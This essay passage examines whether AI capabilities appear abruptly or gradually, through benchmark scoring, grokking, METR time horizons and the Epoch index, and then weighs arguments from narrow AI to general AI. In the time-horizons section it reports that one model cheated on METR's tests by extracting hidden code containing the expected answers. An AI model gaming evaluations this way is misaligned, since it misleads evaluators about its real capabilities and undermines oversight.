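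Schaeffer and colleagues apply this reasoning to tokens. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with a model's size, the chance of getting a whole string right rises much more sharply, especially for longer strings. They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

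Schaeffer and colleagues then checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the model from no credit to full credit. The Brier score avoids this by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. When they switched to it, the jumps they had found in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared.

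They also made image models appear to gain abilities abruptly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They knew of no earlier reports of such jumps in image models.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' predictions of the correct answer improved with size while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement does not explain why scores start to rise sharply at a particular size, or let anyone predict that size.

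A sudden jump in a score is therefore poor evidence that the system itself changed suddenly. The jump can still matter to users. A phone number with nine of its ten digits correct doesn't reach the right person, so a model that recalls numbers this well is useless for looking them up. The ten-step example supports the graded view of what happens inside a system, but it also shows that gradual improvement can make a system abruptly more useful.

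### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring rules. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than by their size. They used MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, to test copies of the models saved at different points in training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all improved markedly only after the loss fell below a certain value.

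This is good evidence of a tipping point, but a tipping point can be a bend in a curve rather than a vertical step. A child who has just learned what the symbols on a clock mean will start to get better at telling the time, but may improve slowly.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous properties of a small model's output during training, such as average word length and vocabulary, instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. It finds that several of these properties change abruptly at the same point in training, which a scoring rule can hardly explain. But the result concerns one small model as it learns, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory builds a larger model.

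Another objection is that a smooth measure can be the wrong one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a measure should be judged by how it relates to mastery of the task, not only by its mathematical form. If the correct sum is 4,872, then 4,871 is not nearly correct, so counting correct digits may give a model credit for something that isn't addition. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability that is abrupt under one measure and gradual under another should count as emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents the question as contested.

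The later work does not support the original 2022 claim, since most of the published jumps depended on strict scoring. But it also makes it hard to argue that every jump is an illusion.

### Sudden generalisation late in training

Grokking is the clearest case of a sudden change in what a network can do. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on tables of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour dial. Each network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. In one experiment, a network learned the entries it had seen almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the others. For most of that time, it seemed only to have memorised the answers it had seen.

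Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotation, like the hand of a clock, which gives the right answer for every entry in the table. This mechanism developed gradually while the score on unseen entries stayed low. The score rose sharply near the end, as further training removed the memorised answers. The sudden jump in behaviour therefore came from a real but gradual change of method, from memorising to calculating.

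It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. The small networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is usually trained on most of its text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that grokking therefore needs a different definition for these models, because their training has no clear period after memorisation is complete.

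Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, propose an analogue of grokking based on which phrases have already appeared in a model's training. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and identify the phrase in each pair that carries the difference. For five kinds of grammatical rule, they found that the ability to generalise arrived late. The model's internal representations of grammatical concepts also became better at predicting which sentence was correct. However, the result concerns individual rules and does not suggest that a model learns all of them at once.

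### How steady growth makes one benchmark shoot up

A benchmark can also jump when no step-by-step task or strict scoring rule is involved, simply because it covers a limited range of difficulty. Let *a* be a system's ability and *d* the difficulty of a benchmark, and suppose that the expected score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose that ability rises by exactly half a unit every month for four years:

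| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 12 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 18 | −3 | 5% |
| 24 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 36 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 48 | 12 | 99.999% |

Ability grows by six units every year, but the score barely moves in the first and last years and goes from about 5% to about 95% in a single year between them. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that progress had started suddenly and then stopped. The score on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems would rise more slowly.

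The flat stretch at the end is called saturation. A saturated benchmark cannot distinguish a system that has just mastered it from one that is far better. The flat stretch at the start is often deliberate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmark makers often select problems that current models fail.

Real scores fit this picture only loosely. When Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks, S-shaped curves fit best for MMLU, advanced science and programming, but a straight line fit best for school arithmetic and competition mathematics. The curve for programming levels off at 104%, an impossible score. Each benchmark has only seven to ten data points, too few to show much about the exact shape.

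### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose especially fast in 2025 and 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the AGI Society.

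The two scores come from different sets of problems: the original 50, and a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a model cannot get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. The corrections may explain some of the rise but hardly most of it, unless errors were far more common in Tier 4 than in the other tiers.

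Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to ARC Prize. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, or 99.9% with the set-up that preserves its reasoning between moves.

The formula above converts the 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% scores into values of about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5 for ability minus difficulty. The gain was therefore 4.5 units in the first four months and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Measured this way, Astra's result continued a very fast but steady rise, although ARC Prize called it a step-function change. The same three scores can support either description, depending on the scale. Three points are too few to establish a trend, however, and the logistic curve is only a rough guide because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on efficiency.

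### Time horizons

One way to avoid saturation is to use tasks that range from trivial to very hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses such tasks to measure a model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model works.

Kwa and colleagues built the original version in three stages:

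1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a program, and the longest took many hours.
2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and researchers estimated the times for tasks that no one had attempted.
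3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures.

The curve is:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function as before. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%.

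Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour should do about this well:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The fitted curve makes this decline look smoother than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its 50% success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks, and only part from inconsistent results on the same task.

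Horizons have grown regularly, doubling about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR found that steady doubling fitted these data much better than a straight line or a curve that heads towards infinity at a fixed date.

Growth then seems to have sped up. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. This is a large change in the growth rate rather than a sudden jump in the horizon itself.

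Part of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, switching to the new task suite reduced the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

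By 2026 the best models were almost too capable for the suite to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not measure reliably above that.

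GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's post on its evaluation of the model (2026) says the result depends heavily on how one treats these attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR endorses neither figure. The lower one would put Sol behind Mythos Preview, and the higher one would be the largest leap in the history of the measure.

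### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like the time horizon, it uses logistic curves, but Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores rather than from how long people take. Epoch gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that together best reproduce all the scores.

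This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 40% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scored 95%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scored 10% and the latest model scored 80%. The newer model's two scores link the old model to the latest one, so Epoch can replace a saturated benchmark without breaking the series. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius. A ten-point gain is therefore meaningful, but a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

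The best score on the index, which combines many benchmarks, was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the score had grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, which is close to that rate, even though the best score on one benchmark, FrontierMath Tier 4, went from about 5% to 97.6% over almost exactly the same period.

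Epoch AI finds a similar acceleration in several measures and links it to the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check, because developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming.

### The figures from November 2026

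New evidence in November 2026 made the acceleration look stronger but narrower. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

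The data can show either a jump or a steeper slope, depending on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading because they lie on a steeper line. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

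Two weeks later, METR updated its time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

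Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), goes further and argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He points to OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both. The two findings could both be right, because even the messiest tasks in a test that a computer can mark are tidy compared with most research.

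### Jumps in earlier technologies

If large jumps were common in technology generally, a smooth record in AI would be less reassuring. In *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of travel and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts measured the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If the length of the world's longest bridge had been growing by one metre a year, a new bridge 50 metres longer than the last record holder would be a 50-year discontinuity. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress on some measure, and another 53 in which the jump was smaller or the evidence weaker.

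Nuclear weapons, the standard example of a sudden technology, were the most dramatic case. The energy released per kilogram of explosive rose by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the earlier rate of progress. But the researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

The AI cases in the study were less dramatic. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. Nor did the accuracy of image recognition jump that much with AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks.

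The study found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but many of the trends cover decades or centuries, so a jump in any particular year was rare. The researchers were also looking for likely examples of jumps, which makes the sample a poor guide to how often they happen in technology as a whole. The study is good evidence that large jumps occur and are unusual, but we can't infer from it whether AI will have one.

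### How a smooth index can hide a threshold

An average can rise smoothly even if everything in it changes abruptly. Suppose an index is the mean of forty abilities, each scored out of 100, and every month one of them jumps from 0 to 100 overnight. The index climbs by 2.5 points a month for more than three years, and its graph is almost a straight line. If a model learned thousands of grammatical rules, each suddenly but at a different time, it would also seem to learn grammar gradually.

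Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale the last increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Both graphs are accurate, and we would need a separate reason to think that one doubling, or one ECI point, represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

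An index also provides no evidence about abilities its tests leave out, and these abilities may include the universality Deutsch has in mind. The smooth trends therefore count against a threshold only if crossing it would quickly improve performance on the kinds of tasks METR and Epoch measure.

METR's newer tasks come closer to what believers in a threshold care about, since designing a useful evaluation requires some original thought. But a record of no useful designs is ambiguous in the same way as a score of zero on the ten-step task, because the models might be far from producing a useful one or might already get most of the steps right. If they start to succeed next year, the score alone will not show whether the ability appeared suddenly. METR could find out more if, before then, its staff graded each part of every design, including failed ones.

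## The argument from narrow AI to general AI

The inference from existing AI systems to fully general ones comes in three versions, whose conclusions differ greatly in strength:

- The refuting version: some people claim that machines can do nothing that takes intelligence. Existing AI systems do such things, so the claim is false.
- The deductive version: narrow AI exists, and general AI differs from it only in degree. Whatever people can attain in part, they can attain in full. General AI is therefore possible.
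- The inductive version: AI has kept getting more general, so it will probably become fully general.

The deductive version is a reconstruction, since people rarely set out their premises like this. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman came close in their 1963 collection of AI papers, *Computers and Thought*. They placed existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence", asked whether there was any reason to suppose that programs would never reach human capabilities, and answered "None whatever." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes this passage in order to attack it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

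Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, asserted something like the inductive version in 1957. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". A year later, he and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that their predictions required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

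### What existing systems refute

The refuting version is sound if "takes intelligence" means that people need intelligence to do the task, and in that sense it was already sound when computers were new. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel points out that by 1946 computers could carry out long calculations, which people had until then considered a privilege of human intelligence.

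A sceptic can reply that calculation never needed intelligence. To prevent this reply, the computer scientist Paul Armer suggested that people agree in advance on a clearly defined task that only humans can do, and that everyone therefore counts as thinking, and then see whether a machine ever does it.

Dreyfus took up the suggestion and listed several tasks that he thought no digital computer could do, including translating natural languages, solving riddles and recognising varied and distorted patterns. He put chess and Go in a separate group of tasks, at which he expected computers to have only limited success.

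Digital computers now translate between languages, read messy handwriting and beat the best human players at chess and Go, so Dreyfus was wrong about what they could do. He was closer to the truth about programming when he argued that explicit, step-by-step rules would not be enough. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose parts do not each perform a simple, easily described function. This describes artificial neural networks fairly well, although today's networks run on digital chips.

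The refuting version of the argument proves little because it targets such a weak claim, that machines can do nothing that takes intelligence. One example of narrow AI is enough to refute that claim, but no number of such examples shows that machines can do everything that takes intelligence.

### Progress that has a limit

The deductive version is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The easiest one to reject is that people can fully attain anything they can partly attain. A particle accelerator is a counterexample. Physicists can always make a particle go a little faster, but the energy this takes grows without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light. The table gives the energy in multiples of mc², the energy equivalent to the particle's mass.

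| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Energy needed to reach it from rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 21 |
| 99.99% | 70 |
| 100% | No finite amount is enough |

Even if the graded view is correct, and narrow and general AI are on one continuum, it doesn't follow that anyone can get from one end to the other. Speed is also a continuum, but a particle with mass can reach 99.99% of the speed of light and never 100%.

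The comparison has its own weakness, because human intelligence, unlike the speed of light, is not an upper limit. People already have human-level intelligence, so reaching it cannot require infinite resources. The particle is a better analogy for a system that could solve every computable problem. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) uses the analogy for AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. It warns that AI systems may improve quickly at first and then need ever more resources for ever smaller gains.

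Progress with one method can also level off even though another method can reach the goal. Propeller aircraft kept getting faster in the 1930s, but propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound. Someone who extrapolated from their speed records to supersonic flight would have been right that it was possible but wrong about how to do it. The first piloted aircraft to fly faster than sound in level flight, in 1947, had a rocket engine.

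Limits can also be practical. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move ahead for each side means considering about 1,200 sequences, and looking five moves ahead for each side means considering nearly 3 quadrillion. Dreyfus argued that because of this growth, the difference in degree between simple and complex games "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind".

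Deep Blue eventually overcame the obstacle in chess. Shadbolt's history of AI methods, *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), reports that it evaluated 100 to 200 million positions a second. Even at the higher speed, it would have needed about five months to check all 3 quadrillion sequences, so it also used rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. Later machines can therefore overcome a practical limit that stopped earlier ones.

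The premise that general AI differs from narrow AI only in degree is also disputed. People who believe in a real threshold between the two deny it, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) objects for a different reason. It argues that general intelligence has several separate requirements, including a body, an understanding of causes and participation in a culture, and that meeting one is not progress on the others.

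*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that many open problems in AI are problems of adapting to new conditions, and that progress on them is progress on problems any AGI would have to solve. The two papers are partly compatible. Solving one problem that AGI requires brings AGI closer, even if it does nothing to solve the others. But it isn't evidence that the others can be solved, and if they can't be, AGI will never be built.

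### The first-step fallacy

The main objection to inferring general AI from narrow AI came from machine translation. In the early 1950s researchers quickly learned to make computers look up words and replace them with foreign equivalents, and many came to believe that a working translation system was close. Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, later explained why this was an illusion. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he wrote that the problems already solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard.

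Bar-Hillel's best-known example of a hard problem is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that a program would need general knowledge of the world to see this, and that nobody could supply it. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, also complained that the pursuit of full automation was delaying useful centres where computers would do part of the work and people the rest.

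The "first-step fallacy", as Bar-Hillel called it, is the mistake of treating an early success as the first step toward a goal without evidence that further steps will reach it. The phrase "first step" makes the mistake easy because it assumes that the goal can be reached this way.

Dreyfus made the fallacy famous. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. A man at the top of a 30-metre tree is closer to the moon by a little less than a ten-millionth of the distance, but climbing more trees will not take him there. In a 2012 history of first-step fallacies, Dreyfus compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a hill and assumes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

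He also rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's argument as if a fifteenth-century alchemist had made it. The alchemist admits that his results are still at the low end of the continuum of substances, but says nobody has proved there is any obstacle between them and the philosopher's stone, which would turn any element into any other. The parody works because the alchemist's argument has the same form and is obviously bad. The fact that nobody has proved something impossible is only weak evidence that a particular method will achieve it.

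Dreyfus added that scientists eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had stopped doing alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus. The alchemists were therefore right that the goal was possible, but their early successes were no evidence for it, because those successes had nothing to do with the method that finally worked.

The dispute over trees and moons is partly about the word "progress". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rising score over a very broad set of tasks, in the spirit of Legg and Hutter's formula. By that definition, any increase in the score is progress, whatever happens next. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that a scale of progress towards general intelligence assumes a gradual path exists. It suggests that general intelligence may depend on discoveries that nobody has made and that perhaps nobody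 ever will make. A score that accurately measures what systems do now can therefore still be a poor guide to how far they will get.

Proponents of this objection have sometimes claimed more than it supports. Dreyfus argued that early success was poor evidence of later success, but he also concluded in 1965 that AI was already close to its limit. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT replied that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed. Dreyfus had also mocked chess programs for playing poorly, and had lost a game to one called Mac Hack by the time Papert replied.

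Bar-Hillel's example is also out of date, since any leading language model can explain what "pen" means in his sentence. He was right that the methods of the 1950s would not solve the problem but wrong that it had no solution. The first-step fallacy is a mistake about evidence, so someone who commits it may still reach a true conclusion.

### Mitchell's version of the objection

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) updates the objection. It describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, the first of which is that "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Mitchell writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the field is much further along towards general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, which includes the everyday knowledge of objects,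 space and other people that infants begin to acquire before they can speak.

The name she gives the fallacy can mislead because it sounds like a rejection of the graded view. A summary of her talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes the mistake more precisely as the idea that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress towards general AI. Someone can believe that generality comes in degrees and still reject that idea. Between 1997 and 2017, for example, chess programs became far stronger without becoming any more general.

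Mitchell lists three systems that people called first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. She also includes the expert systems of the 1980s in her account of AI's past disappointments. The developments that followed these successes varied widely.

### Chess programs, expert systems and GPT-3

The claims about chess began long before Deep Blue. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board, and Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that programs had "at least entered the arena of human play". Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to Dreyfus, the three men's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960.

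Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Shadbolt recalls that people announced the imminent arrival of AGI, and Mitchell quotes a description of the machine as "the first step of an AI revolution". But IBM's engineers found it hard to apply what they had learned to other tasks. According to the magazine American Heritage, most people soon decided that the match had shown only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. Even in board games, the next major advance required a method that Deep Blue lacked. Later programs such as AlphaGo relied heavily on neural networks that learned which positions were promising.

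Expert systems were more useful. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules, such as one Shadbolt gives for blood tests: if a patient's white blood cell count is below 2,500, then the count is low. A program could chain hundreds of such rules to reach a diagnosis. Companies used these systems in medicine, aerospace and manufacturing, and governments invested heavily. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to put ambitious AI at the centre of a new generation of computers, and an American programme funded work towards general AI.

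Expert systems failed as a route to general AI because they were brittle. If a clerk entered a patient's white blood cell count as 450 instead of 4,500, a medical program would report a dangerous shortage. A doctor who saw that the patient was healthy would suspect a typing error, but the program would accept the number unless somebody had written a rule to catch it. Mitchell explains that the specialists relied on common sense without realizing it, so it never became part of the rules. From 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to supply that common sense with Cyc, a vast database that people entered by hand. Decades of work on it did not produce general intelligence.

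Watson looked more general than either. In 2011 it beat the best human players of Jeopardy!, a quiz show with questions on almost any subject. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems" and then tried to make it do a doctor's work. Shadbolt reports that this produced assistants for routine tasks, not anything like an accomplished physician, whose work often involves changes in task and context.

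GPT-3 is the hardest case for the objection. Mitchell writes that people called it a "step toward general intelligence", but her source dates from 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so the phrase may have referred to something earlier. Shadbolt, who was also sceptical, described GPT-3 in 2022 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but wrote that AI systems remained narrow and that AGI was unlikely any time soon.

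Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 had successors that took on more and more kinds of work, including competition mathematics, long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-3 was clearly a step towards these models, whether or not they ever become fully general.

### Why GPT-3 was a different kind of step

One reply to Mitchell is that GPT-3's most important ability was few-shot learning, or learning to do a task from a few examples. A user could show the model three restaurant reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", add a fourth without a label, and the model would usually label it correctly. The next user could give it three dates in American format with their European equivalents and ask it to convert a fourth, without anyone having to retrain the model or write a new program.

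GPT-3 is an advance in generality because it can pick up new tasks from examples, which widens the range of things it can do. The tree-climbing analogy fits chess programs much better than it fits GPT-3.

Mitchell could answer that the model had probably seen many reviews and dates in training, so it may have used the examples to identify a familiar task rather than to learn a new one. That is a fair point about these two tasks, but a system that can already do thousands of tasks, and can tell from three examples which one a user wants, is still much more general than Deep Blue.

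Defenders of GPT-3 can also point out that its successors build on the same method. Developers of leading language models still start with the kind of training that produced GPT-3, in which a large neural network learns to predict text, and then add further training, such as rewarding correct answers. In 2026, R&D World quoted OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that improving the first stage "makes all the other steps much easier". Alchemists, by contrast, had to abandon alchemy, and the builders of expert systems mostly had to abandon hand-written rules.

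This continuity is evidence of a lot of progress toward general AI, but it doesn't show that the same approach will get there. Bar-Hillel's warning applies here too, because the tasks that language models cannot yet do may be the hardest ones. Brockman said in the same year that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. Like GPT-5's score of 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, that figure is a poor guide to how much work remains.

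### Extrapolating from scale

The inductive version is most persuasive for language models because their improvement follows measured patterns called scaling laws. When developers train a model with more data and computing power, its errors in predicting text fall by a fairly predictable amount. According to the argument, if this pattern continues, the models will become more capable until they are fully general.

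Gary Marcus rejects this extrapolation. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he said of scaling laws, "They're empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is not a law of nature, and after holding for decades it slowed as transistors approached the size of molecules. Marcus thinks scaling has begun to fade in the same way. He cites Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he called "just okay" after three years of promises.

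A scaling law might also hold forever without leading to general AI. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set of predictions wrong, and every tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the remaining errors. The first increase reduces the error rate to 8%, the second to 6.4% and the tenth to about 1.1%. By then the model uses ten billion times as much computing power as at the start. The law still holds, but long before that point nobody could afford the next improvement. Even a model that predicts text almost perfectly may lack abilities that are hard to learn from text.

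Supporters of scaling can reply that progress can continue after one trend ends. When Moore's law slowed, engineers kept increasing computing power in other ways, such as building specialised chips that do many calculations at once. Similarly, training language models to reason step by step brought new gains when many people thought that making them bigger was becoming less worthwhile.

The record since Marcus's lecture suggests that progress did not stall at GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, kept rising at about its earlier rate from GPT-5 to Astra. This counts against his claim that progress is fading, but less against his more general claim that the models have a structural flaw, which he says he described in 1998. He argues that they often fail on tasks outside what they were trained on. Average scores on familiar kinds of test could rise even if the models still had that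 flaw.

Marcus recommends combining different methods, each suited to a different part of the problem, and he admires AlphaFold because it is so specialised. If he is right about the flaw in today's models, more general systems may need a different method. That would undermine the claim that current methods lead to general AI, but it would not show that general AI is unlikely. The inductive version of the argument often confuses these two claims. It starts from the fact that AI as a whole has become more general, which has happened through several changes of method, and ends with a forecast about whichever method is currently succeeding.

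### When an early success is evidence

Probability theory explains why an early success is sometimes good evidence that a route leads to general AI and sometimes almost none. Suppose we think a certain route has a 50% chance of leading to general AI, and it then produces an impressive success. To update our estimate, we need to know how likely that success was if the route does lead to general AI, and how likely it was if the route does not.

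Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(leads | success) = P(success | leads) × P(leads) / [P(success | leads) × P(leads) + P(success | doesn't) × P(doesn't)]

If success had a probability of 0.9 on a route that leads to general AI and 0.6 on one that doesn't, then after a success the probability that the route leads to general AI is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If the second number is 0.2 instead, that probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The table also gives the probability after a failure.

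| Chance of success if the route leads to general AI | Chance of success if it doesn't | Our estimate after a success | Our estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of looking only at the left-hand column. A machine on the way to general intelligence would surely be able to play chess, so people count good chess as a sign of general intelligence without asking how likely good chess was otherwise. It was probably quite likely for a machine that could examine over a hundred million positions a second, so Deep Blue's victory should barely have changed anyone's estimate. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* makes the same point when it warns that an apparent step towards general intelligence may have a simpler explanation.

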